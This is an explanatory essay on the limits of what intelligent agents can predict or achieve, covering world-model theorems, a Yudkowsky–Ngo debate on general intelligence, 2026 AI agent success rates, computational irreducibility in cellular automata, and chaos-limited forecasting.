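The proof treats the agent as a gambler. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability p, and an observer wants to find p. The observer gives the agent the goal of pressing the button ten times and getting either of two results, at most r openings or more than r. The agent's first action commits it to one of these results. If p is 0.3, the chance of at most two openings is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than r" when r is 2 and switches to "at most r" when r is 3.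 The observer infers from this switch that p is about 0.3.

For an imperfect agent the switch is less precise, and the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If p is one half and the agent is perfect, goals of depth 51 determine p to within 0.1, and goals of depth 5,001 to within 0.01. An agent that achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate has δ = 0.75, which doubles these errors. So even a mediocre agent must contain an accurate model if it maintains that rate on very long goals of every kind. If p is 0.01, however, the error at depth 51 can be as large as 0.02, which is twice p, so the agent may know almost nothing about rare events.

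Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model. These agents have to know which action is most likely to work immediately, but not how likely it is to work. The researchers tested a version of the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. This result is encouraging, though the environment was very small.

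*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, allowing agents that choose at random and environments that they can only partly see. For random agents, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two options always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. In the extension to hidden states, the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. The result fails if the goals are defined by what the agent observes, because an agent that sees nothing can be as good as possible at such goals without knowing anything.

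These theorems concern probabilities. An agent that knows a fair coin lands heads half the time has a perfect model of the coin but still can't predict the next toss. Its failure rate δ is also zero, because no agent could do better. The model in these theorems also covers only one step at a time, and working out where a million steps lead may still take a great deal of work. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can be reliable at long tasks only in environments whose workings are feasible to learn.

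### From hard problems to steering the world

Yudkowsky's case for danger depends on the broader inference that an AI able to solve hard enough problems in science and engineering would have most of what it takes to steer the world. He thinks this because both tasks are essentially searches through possible actions for one whose predicted consequences meet some criterion. Part of his evidence is that people evolved to make handaxes and deal with one another, and later used the same brains to prove theorems.

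Human history is weak evidence that a machine trained on mathematics must become a general mind. Evolution never selected anyone for proving theorems, so the first brain to prove one was bound to have evolved for something else. Its example shows only that a general mind can do mathematics.

In an online conversation that Soares moderated in late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed over whether AI without general intelligence could do science. Ngo expected such systems to become better at research than people of low intelligence, who do have general intelligence and whose brains work in much the same way as Einstein's. He argued that it would be a strange coincidence if the limits of narrow AI fell in the small gap between those people and Einstein, so a narrow system that surpassed them would probably surpass Einstein too.

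Yudkowsky rejected the starting point. He suspected that training without much general intelligence would stop yielding improvements before a system matched the least able people, and he thought GPT-3's scientific prose was no closer to science than a calculator's arithmetic. He said it would be quite weird to live for a long time with AIs that could converse like people and run their own companies but were still not much good at science.

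As a test, Ngo then suggested giving people at the tenth percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers about inflation and prices with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook. He added that even a model that could argue competently with an economics professor would show no scientific ability if it was repeating arguments from the internet. Ngo replied that this made it harder to find tests on which they would make different predictions. This is a real problem, because if a system counts as generally intelligent only once it makes discoveries, the claim that narrow systems make none is true by definition, and watching AI progress can't confirm or refute it.

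They also disagreed about how suddenly AI's abilities would start to matter. Ngo thought that culture had transformed human prospects abruptly because no other species could supply what early humans lacked. With AI, he expected people to fill in for whatever it can't yet do. Yudkowsky agreed that this would limit AI's early economic effects. But he expected the history of AI to contain thresholds too, and he pointed out that an AI might run on more hardware, whereas human brains can't be joined into a larger mind.

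Soares has described powerful optimisers as systems that funnel history towards an outcome. History happens only once, so this description depends on what counts as an alternative. In one sense, the alternatives are what an observer thinks could have happened, and the system funnels history by producing an outcome that is improbable relative to them. The bit measure is based on this idea. In the other sense, the alternatives are courses of action that the system itself considered and chose among. A driver on the way to the airport funnels history in both senses, while a house fire does so only in the first, because it reduces almost any arrangement of furniture to ash but does not choose among options.

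When a reader raised this ambiguity, Yudkowsky preferred to consider the work a system does before the kind of engine that does it. That order is reasonable for explaining what makes a system powerful, but inferring general steering requires knowing something about the engine, because a system such as a fire can do work without being able to pursue a different goal. The inference holds only for a system that can get around unfamiliar obstacles and take on new targets, and whose problem extends into the world. A program that plays Pac-Man perfectly affects the world by changing a screen, but its perfect play is harmless because nothing outside the maze would improve its score.

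A rival view is that talk of goals adds nothing to a description of the mechanism. A missile turns because a signal from a sensor moves its fins, and saying that it also "wants" to hit the aircraft explains no further movement. Virgo and colleagues give this view some support by treating goals as something an observer attributes to a system, but they add that the patterns that make the attribution possible are real features of the system.

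The view is correct for someone who knows the whole mechanism and can work out what it will do, but few people can do this for a taxi driver or a neural network with billions of parameters. The passenger on the way to the airport could still predict the arrival, while a neurologist with a partial map of the driver's brain could not. But descriptions in terms of goals fail without warning. Someone who knows only that a thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees will make the wrong prediction when there is a candle under the sensor, while someone who has looked inside the thermostat will make the right one. A prediction that an AI will pursue an end by whatever means work could fail in the same way if the AI has pursued that end only in familiar conditions.

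### Uneven abilities in 2026

OpenAI's use of AI agents provides a test of these inferences. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work. The table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some of the table's categories are broader than others and may overlap.

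| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Monitoring a training run and launching one involve the same software and colleagues, yet the success rate is 79% for monitoring and 35% for launching. Someone who had seen only the monitoring would have badly overestimated the success rate for launching. However, the figures don't measure how hard each task was, and a skilled person might also find serving code the hardest task on the list. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved, so the rise since March may partly reflect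 that change rather than greater ability.

Technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that test designers favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that forecasts based on such tests greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. These tests are another unfair sample, which is a reason to distrust extrapolation from benchmarks to office work, but not to expect progress in office work to stop.

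The training objective doesn't explain the table either. The agents that do well at monitoring training runs and those that do badly at writing serving code come from the same kind of training, so no one could have predicted from a description of that training which would do well. The theorem of Richens and colleagues about world models requires a minimum level of success at every goal in a large class, but agents could average 79% while failing completely at some tasks. Most likely, the agents have good models of some parts of their environment and poor models of others.

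AI systems that can solve very hard problems have so far not been equally good at running a research programme. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about nine decades. Yet the company's researchers think they are still better than the agents at choosing which ideas to pursue, and they credit people with most of the main ideas behind its GPT-6 models. This is evidence against the claim that the two abilities must arrive together, but only weak evidence that AI will remain worse at choosing ideas. One of the researchers doubted that the human advantage would last.

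An agent with a low success rate can also have a large effect. OpenAI says that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped improve the software that serves its models and cut the cost of serving them by 20%, although OpenAI's agents fail most often on serving code. If an agent succeeds one time in four and its attempts are independent, four attempts give a 68% chance of at least one success. The true figure is probably lower, because real attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reasons. Somebody also has to be able to tell which attempt worked. When a quick test can show this, as it often can with software, an agent that usually fails may still be worth running.

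## Processes with no shortcut: computational irreducibility

An agent with a perfect model of each step of a process may still need a lot of computation to predict where a million steps lead. Sometimes a formula gives the answer almost at once, but Wolfram thinks that many systems have no such formula, so even the most intelligent agent could not find one. His evidence comes mainly from cellular automata, which are simple enough to run by hand.

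### Rule 90 and Rule 30

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together, step by step, according to one fixed rule. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam introduced the idea in the 1940s. In an elementary cellular automaton, the cells form a single row and each is either black (1) or white (0). A cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Each rule is named after the number its eight results form in binary.

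| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. From a single black cell, the first four rows are 1, 101, 10001 and 1010101. This pattern follows the binomial coefficients, the numbers in Pascal's triangle. Call the starting row number 0. In row t, the cell 2k places from the left edge of the pattern is black if

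t! ÷ (k! (t − k)!)

is odd. Cells at an odd distance from the edge are always white.

The coefficient can be checked without calculating the factorials, because it is odd exactly when k, written in binary, has no 1 where t has a 0. For example, t = 1,000,000 is 11110100001001000000 in binary, and k = 64 is 1000000. The single 1 in 64 lines up with a 1 in the million, so in row one million the cell 128 places from the edge is black. The million has seven 1s, which allow 2⁷ = 128 values of k, so that row contains exactly 128 black cells among 2,000,001. Running the automaton to that row would take about a trillion cell updates.

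Under Rule 30, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The left side soon develops stripes, while the middle looks random. Nobody knows a formula, like the one for Rule 90, that gives the colour of the middle cell in row one million, so the way to find it is to run the automaton. When Wolfram began running all 256 rules in 1981, he expected simple rules to produce simple behaviour, and he says he would never have imagined what Rule 30 does.

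### Wolfram's inference

Wolfram sorted automata into those that settle down, those that repeat or form nested patterns, those that look random, and those that mix order with apparent randomness. He conjectured that most of the random-looking and mixed ones are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their results with much less work than it takes to run them.

However, a process that looks random can have a shortcut. *Setting the Demons Loose* gives Rule 90 as an example of a random-looking automaton, and it does look random from a disordered starting row. A formula can still predict its later cells, because each one is black if an odd number of particular starting cells are black.

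Wolfram's argument for extending irreducibility from automata to nature runs roughly as follows:

1. Every natural process is a computation, in that it gets from one state to the next by following rules.
2. Nearly all processes that are not obviously simple can carry out equally sophisticated computations. This is the Principle of Computational Equivalence.
3. A brain or an AI that predicts such a process is also carrying out a computation, so it is no more sophisticated than the process.
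4. The predictor therefore can't systematically jump ahead.

The principle is a conjecture. It implies that nearly every complicated process is universal, meaning that with the right starting state it could carry out any computation that a computer can. Mathematicians have proved universality for only a few automata. Even a universal process can be easy to predict from some starting states. Rule 110 is universal, but under it an all-white row stays white forever.

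The principle also does not fully support the last step of the argument, because irreducibility concerns how many steps a computation takes, and equal sophistication does not determine that number. "Systematically" is therefore an important qualification. Wolfram denies that a general method exists, which leaves room for any number of successes in particular cases.

Irreducibility also doesn't prevent anyone from running the steps faster than the process does. If somebody colours in Rule 30 by hand at one row a minute, a laptop can compute a month's worth of rows in a few seconds, which predicts an apparently irreducible process weeks ahead without skipping any steps. This won't work for every molecule of air in a room, because there are far too many for any computer to simulate as fast as they move.

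### What is proved

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that some computations have no large shortcut, a result known as the time hierarchy theorem. One example is deciding whether a program, given its own text as input, will answer yes within n³ steps, where n is the program's length. Running the program for n³ steps settles the question.

Suppose a program Q could always predict, in far fewer than n³ steps, whether a program given its own text will answer yes within n³ steps. We could then write a program D that runs Q on whatever text it receives and gives the opposite answer. D would also finish in far fewer than n³ steps. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Q predicts, so Q is wrong about D. Therefore, no such Q exists.

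The theorem needs no unproved assumptions, but it only establishes that every fast method fails on some program, in this case one written to make that method fail. The theorem doesn't set a minimum on the work needed to predict Rule 30.

Results about Rule 110 come closer to Wolfram's claim. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, describes how to turn any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a starting row from which Rule 110 simulates the machine. Researchers first thought the simulation would take exponentially many rows. A 50-step computation might then have needed 2⁵⁰ rows, which one could have predicted quickly by running the 50 steps directly. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that the number of rows grows only as a fixed power of the number of steps.

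Predicting Rule 110 is therefore P-complete. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it efficiently. If many processors working at once could predict Rule 110 very quickly, they could also solve every other problem in P very quickly.

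Some problems do speed up this way. One processor needs 1,023 successive additions to add up 1,024 numbers, but 512 processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in P can't be sped up so drastically, because each step needs the result of the one before. If they are right, predicting Rule 110 is inherently serial.

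Even if they are right, P-completeness leaves room for large speed-ups. It would rule out cutting a million successive steps to a few hundred, but not necessarily to 1,000. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) constructs P-complete automata that take n^k steps to simulate n steps of a Turing machine, where k can be any whole number. If k is 3, the automaton needs a billion steps to do what the machine does in 1,000. Anyone who recognises the machine can run it directly instead.

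A smaller speed-up is possible for every elementary automaton. The colours of 30 neighbouring cells determine the middle ten cells ten steps later, so a table with 2³⁰ entries (about a billion) can replace 100 cell updates with one look-up. Irreducibility therefore has to mean that no *much* faster method exists, but Wolfram did not define "much" in his original account.

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) tried to define computational irreducibility exactly in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. *Setting the Demons Loose* explains that, under their definition, a process is irreducible if no other method requires work that grows more slowly with the number of steps than simulation does, and if every other method has to pass through close equivalents of the simulation's intermediate states. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no computation of such a process can be faster than simulating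 it. Zwirn later refined the definition in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*.

*Setting the Demons Loose* objects that growth rates are decisive only in the very long run. Two programs whose work grows at the same rate can differ in actual speed, and over any finite time the faster one can predict the slower. This is a fair point about forecasting, though a twofold speedup is hardly a shortcut.

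### Predictors inside the world

Another kind of limit applies however much computing power a machine has. Suppose a computer answers yes by switching on a lamp and no by leaving it off, and it must answer the question "Will your lamp be off at noon?" by noon. If it switches the lamp on, it has said the lamp will be off, and if it leaves the lamp off, it has said the lamp will be on, so either answer is wrong.

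In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) builds a general theory from reasoning of this kind. It covers any physical device that observes, predicts or remembers, and its results hold whatever the laws of physics are. Wolpert compares them to the halting theorem, which establishes that no single program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that the limits on prediction remain even if the universe has only finitely many states or the predictor is more powerful than any Turing machine.

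Two devices also can't both predict everything about each other if people can ask them any pair of questions at the same time. For example, someone could ask device A, "Will B answer yes?" and device B, "Will A answer no?" If A answers yes and is right, B answers yes. If B is also right, A answers no, which is a contradiction. A contradiction also follows if A answers no.

These theorems rule out a device that perfectly predicts everything, including itself. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* draws the related conclusion that no computer inside the universe can process information faster than the universe does. But an AI could fail on the lamp question and still forecast elections extremely well. The result about pairs of devices also allows one-way prediction, so an AI might predict people who can't predict it.

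### Networks that tried to jump ahead

In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts for predicting an automaton's behavior. The network had 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Wolfram trained it on 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide, from one automaton. The network received the top half of each pattern and had to produce the bottom half.

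The network continued simple patterns correctly. It got the general appearance of complicated ones roughly right but the details wrong, and small errors led to larger ones further down. More training helped, but Wolfram thought the network probably wouldn't get much better. He added that it had sometimes improved suddenly during training, so he couldn't be sure.

Wolfram trained another network on sample solutions to the three-body problem, which is to work out the paths of three masses that attract one another by gravity. Given new starting positions and velocities, the network predicted simple paths fairly well but did worse as the paths became more complicated. Wolfram took this as further evidence that the problem is irreducible, and regarded its sensitivity to small measurement errors as a separate matter.

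These 2024 results are for small networks. GPT-3, released four years earlier, had 175 billion parameters, more than 200,000 times as many as the automaton network. If no shortcut exists, a larger network wouldn't find one either, but a small network can easily miss a shortcut that does exist. In Rule 90, for example, a cell is black after 63 steps exactly when an odd number of 64 particular starting cells are black. This formula is very short, but changing any one of the 64 cells reverses the answer, and networks trained by many small adjustments are known to be bad at learning such functions from examples. A network could therefore fail on Rule 90 in much the same way as on an irreducible automaton.

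Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that progress on many important problems requires more serial computation, meaning steps carried out one after another, and not just more parallel computation. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers and processes all of its input at once within each layer. One pass through the network therefore has a fixed number of successive stages, however long the problem is. If some problems in P are inherently serial, a single pass can't solve every case of them.

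Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate results and then reads them back, removes this restriction. A model could write out each row of Rule 110 and reach the right answer in as many rows as the automaton takes. Wolfram suspected in 2023 that ChatGPT could in principle carry out any computation by writing out its intermediate states at great length, though he thought that in practice it did almost entirely "shallow" computation. Liu and colleagues also prove that diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many stages, gain no comparable ability from those stages if their network has a fixed depth.

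Keeping a record of the current state can save a lot of serial work. Suppose several balls roll behind a screen and collide. A video model that tracks their positions and speeds only needs to move them forward one frame at a time, while a model that has lost track must replay every collision since the balls disappeared. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why generated videos often break the laws of physics.

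The limits on parallel computation concern the worst case, and a parallel method may handle most practical cases or give a good enough approximation. When a problem is serial, running 10,000 copies of an AI doesn't shorten the chain of steps, but a faster processor gets through the chain sooner. Machines therefore still have an advantage over people, who work through long calculations very slowly.

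### Pockets of reducibility and coarse-graining

The main reply to Wolfram is that irreducible detail may not matter, and he makes much of this argument himself. He argues that every irreducible process contains infinitely many pockets of reducibility, which are features that can be predicted by a shortcut. Some are easy to check in Rule 30. At the left edge of the pattern, the rule turns 001 into black, 01 followed by either colour into black, and 11 followed by either colour into white. Every row from row 2 onwards therefore begins black, black, white, including row one billion. This prediction is certain and takes almost no computation, but it is hard to find a use for it. Wolfram concedes that it isn't clear in advance how much the pockets will matter for things people care about.

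Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for more useful shortcuts in cellular automata by coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description with a simpler one. They divided the row of cells into blocks of N and replaced each block with a single new symbol, with some different blocks sharing a symbol so that information was lost. They then looked for a new rule that was exact for the simplified row, meaning that running the old rule for N steps and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and running the new rule once. Because the simplified row is N times shorter and needs N times fewer steps, the new rule takes N² times fewer updates.

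Rule 146, for example, makes a cell black if the three cells above it are 001, 100 or 111, and it produces patterns that look random. But three black cells in a row can arise only from five in a row one step earlier, and so from nine in a row three steps earlier. If the cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only when all three of its cells are black, then the blocks, viewed every three steps, follow Rule 128, which makes a cell black only if it and both its neighbours were black. So a stretch of 1,001 black cells shrinks to three after 499 steps, whatever happens around it.

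Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspect that a lack of computing power caused the failures, and they argue that almost every automaton will coarse-grain at a large enough scale.

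The figure of 240 is weaker evidence that automata are predictable than it sounds, because a coarse-grained rule may be as complicated as the original. With blocks of six cells, one coarse-grained version of Rule 110 reduces 64 symbols only to 63. Another reduces Rule 110 to Rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. This works because Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so one can predict only that the sequence will be absent after the start. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this result trivial, and Rule 110 was the only elementary rule they knew to be provably irreducible.

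These studies do clearly prove that an irreducible system can have a predictable part. In their example, each cell holds a letter and a digit, with the letters following Rule 110 and the digits following Rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, but anyone who wants to predict only the digits can ignore the letters. *Setting the Demons Loose* goes too far in claiming that irreducibility always disappears in a coarse-grained view, since nobody in these studies found a simpler version of Rule 30. Its more modest conclusion is sound. Irreducibility rules out perfect precision in every case and forever, but useful predictions rarely need to be perfect, universal or permanent.

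Finding a pocket can also take a lot of computation. For blocks of N cells and two new symbols there are 2 to the power 2^N possible translations, which is 65,536 for blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Checking all the translations for blocks of seven would take about 10²⁸ years at one per millisecond. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) introduced a method that abandons a partly built translation as soon as it leads to a contradiction. The method completed the search on an ordinary laptop and found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules, all with blocks of five or six cells and none with seven. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014) allowed more symbols in *A novel algorithm for coarse-graining of cellular automata* and found that the share of rules with a coarse-grained version rises strongly with block size.

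### Which details an optimiser needs

Whether irreducibility restricts an optimiser depends on its goal as well as on the system. A demolition engineer who only needs a tower to fall inside the fence has a much easier problem than one who needs a particular brick to survive. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves right if the space ahead is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into pairs and kept only the number of cars in each pair. That is enough to see where the jams are, but not to follow a particular car.

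An optimiser can often choose a plan that depends only on predictable features. Wolfram describes technology this way, using the example of a donkey, which has complicated internal processes but which people can use for the simple job of pulling a cart. He makes a similar point about proteins. People usually want to know a protein's general shape and function, not the exact position of every atom, and neural networks can often predict the overall shape. Their predictions agree well with experiments for simple structures, but often less well for complicated ones.

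A search can also hit a target inside a complicated process without finding a shortcut. In *What’s Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram looked for a three-colour automaton whose pattern would last exactly 40 steps and then die out. Its rule has 27 entries, so there are about 7.6 trillion possible rules. He repeatedly changed one entry at random, ran the automaton, and discarded the change if it moved the lifetime further from 40, until he found a rule that worked. Different runs found different rules, most of which had no mechanism that a person could follow. Wolfram thinks irreducibility helps the search by providing enough variety to keep it from getting stuck.

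The method works because each trial is short, harmless and easy to repeat. It would not help predict the state of an ecosystem 50 years after the release of a new species, if the answer depends on irreducible detail and there is only one ecosystem to try it on. An optimiser also can't always choose its problems. Wolfram notes that people studying nature often have to deal with things that don't fall in any known pocket. An opponent could deliberately confront an optimiser with such problems.

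### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to see how many pockets of reducibility people have missed. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram wrote that mathematics is ultimately hard because of irreducibility, and he expected that neither people nor AI would ever run out of open questions. He may well be right, but that is no reason to think any particular famous problem is out of reach. A problem can stay open for decades because every proof is enormously long, or because nobody has thought of the right approach.

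Many open mathematical problems turned out to be within AI's reach in 2026. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) recalls saying in January that AI had not had a substantial impact on the subject, but by November he called the advances stunning. According to Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son's generation thrive?*, about 10,000 copies of an OpenAI model worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, which is about 100 years of work for a single copy. They found a case in which a smooth outside force makes the equations of fluid flow break down. Unlike predicting Rule 110, searching for a proof can be split among many copies that try different routes. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers with results on hundreds of problems, and by mid-month it had withdrawn three and revised 14.

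*What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (Wolfram, September 2026) calls AI unquestionably useful to mathematicians. Wolfram values it most for searching the ideas in millions of papers and connecting results that no one person would have read together. But he thinks the core of pure mathematics is people using their imagination to decide which questions to ask. He compares the present alarm about AI with reactions to Mathematica in 1988, when some people also expected software to make mathematics pointless.

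This is mainly a view about what mathematics is for, and it doesn't limit what an AI can work out once someone gives it a question. In the First Proof project, mathematicians supply unpublished research problems to test AI systems. Hindustan Times reports that the best systems solved only a few in February, but their success rate rose to 60–70% by June and 90% by October.

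## Chaos, prediction and control by feedback

Rule 30 is hard to predict only because of the computation, since its starting row can be known exactly. The starting state of a physical system is never known exactly, and in some systems that uncertainty is enough to ruin a forecast even when the computation is easy.

A simple process multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten and drops whatever stands before the decimal point. Repeated steps turn 0.314159 into 0.14159, then 0.4159, and so on. Deleting the first million decimal places gives the exact result of a million steps, without computing each one. But someone who has measured the starting number to six decimal places knows nothing about the result after six steps, because it depends entirely on digits they didn't measure. No amount of intelligence can work those digits out from the first six.

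This is an example of chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially.

### The prediction horizon

Suppose that the uncertainty about a system starts at δ and grows at a rate λ, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. After a time t the uncertainty is δe^(λt). A forecast is useless once the uncertainty reaches Δ, the size of the system itself. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon, T:

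T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

In the example with digits, λ is ln 10 per step, Δ is 1 and δ is one millionth, so T is six steps.

Better measurement extends a forecast only a little, because the forecast's length grows with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. If errors double every day, halving the initial error adds one day, however good the measurement already was. A tenfold improvement adds 3.3 days and a thousandfold improvement adds ten.

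The formula assumes a perfect model and unlimited computing power, so a real forecaster will usually do worse. It also treats λ as constant, but real systems are more chaotic at some times than at others.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied this reasoning to a simplified pinball table. Three discs stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

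Suppose the ball's line of approach is uncertain by a small distance b. Because the disc is curved, the possible paths in a head-on collision meet its surface at angles that differ by b/R, where R is the disc's radius. Reflection doubles the difference, so the paths diverge at an angle of 2b/R. After crossing the gap L to the next disc, they are 2bL/R apart, which is 5b because L is 2.5R. A glancing collision spreads them even more, so each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least five.

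An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across. After 12 bounces, an error of that size has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is larger than the radius of a disc, so the player can't even say whether the ball will hit the next one. The horizon formula gives the same answer with λ equal to ln 5 per bounce:

| Uncertainty at launch | Bounces until it reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
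| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |
| 0.1 picometres | 16.2 |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above it, and each adds only 4.3 bounces.

Quantum mechanics does not rule out the last row for something as heavy as a pinball. Heninger thinks it does, because the uncertainty principle would prevent anyone from fixing the ball's position more finely than an atom's width without disturbing its velocity. But the principle would allow an 80-gram ball to be launched at a metre a second with an error of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which gives a horizon of about 22 bounces. Heat and the roughness of the discs would spoil the prediction well before that, so 12 bounces is still a generous practical estimate. The correction also shows how strong the argument is, because making the initial error ten million times smaller less than doubles the horizon.

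### From chaos to a ceiling on skill

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use cases like this to argue more generally that approximate knowledge of the present does not allow approximate prediction of the future for long. They argue that this holds even if exact knowledge would make the future fully predictable. The paper begins with the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature, and to which nothing would be uncertain. If the world were predictable in that way, a sufficiently intelligent machine could excel at anything.

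The superintelligence in their argument has unlimited computing power and memory but must obey the laws of physics, so any limit on its abilities also applies to every weaker system. They distinguish tasks so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, such as noughts and crosses, from tasks so hard that nothing could do them well, such as predicting chaotic systems far ahead. Since plans depend on predictions, they conclude that intelligence is much less useful in chaotic systems.

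A chaotic system may still have predictable statistics. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A superintelligence might also find patterns that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, however, the statistics themselves drift unpredictably, or settle into one of several quite different patterns depending on how the system starts.

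Heninger and Johnson are most interested in the human brain. Single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically. Nobody knows whether this chaos amplifies atom-sized disturbances enough to affect behaviour, but Heninger and Johnson think it likely makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable. They add that it could make copying a brain in software far harder, because there might be no adequate simplified model of a chaotic neuron. This would matter to someone who wanted to predict what a particular person will do, but less to someone who only wanted the copy to be as capable as the original, because random numbers could then replace the amplified noise.

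The argument that chaos limits prediction is sound, at least for systems that really are chaotic. The inference from limited prediction to limited skill is weaker, because a plan can include observing the system again later.

### How far ahead weather can be predicted

Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when historical averages for the time of year are more accurate. The usual figure for the theoretical limit is two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace that figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

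In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think that better measurements could never overcome such a limit. Small-scale motion, such as the air currents inside a thundercloud, magnifies errors much faster than large weather systems do. As measurements improve, the remaining errors are smaller and therefore grow faster. If halving the initial error extends the forecast by a week the first time, half a week the second, a quarter of a week the third, and so on, the total gain never exceeds two weeks, however accurate the measurements become. Under the simple horizon formula, by contrast, T has no upper limit.

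Later estimates were a little longer. One group calculated in 2019 that reducing starting errors to a tenth of their present size would extend useful forecasts to about 15 days outside the tropics. Simulations that represent individual storms have given limits of about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier. Feeding each prediction back in produces a forecast of any length. They compared GraphCast's forecasts from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, with a reconstruction of the actual weather. They traced the errors back through the network to find small changes to the starting state that would have reduced the errors, made those changes, and repeated the procedure over longer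 and longer periods.

The adjusted starting states reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and every one of the 732 forecasts improved by at least 77%. In a subset of 61 forecasts adjusted over 32 days, the large-scale pressure pattern remained accurate enough to be useful for 27.5 days. At 33 days, it was still detectably more accurate than in an ordinary forecast.

Nobody can forecast the weather this way, because choosing the starting state requires knowing the following weeks' weather. Likewise, someone who has watched the digit process for 30 steps can afterwards write down 30 digits of the starting number. The result is still interesting because GraphCast's grid cells are about 110 km wide at the equator, far too coarse to represent thunderclouds. If small-scale errors destroyed all large-scale information within two weeks, no starting state on such a grid should let the model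 follow the real weather for a month. Vonich and Hakim therefore suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly.

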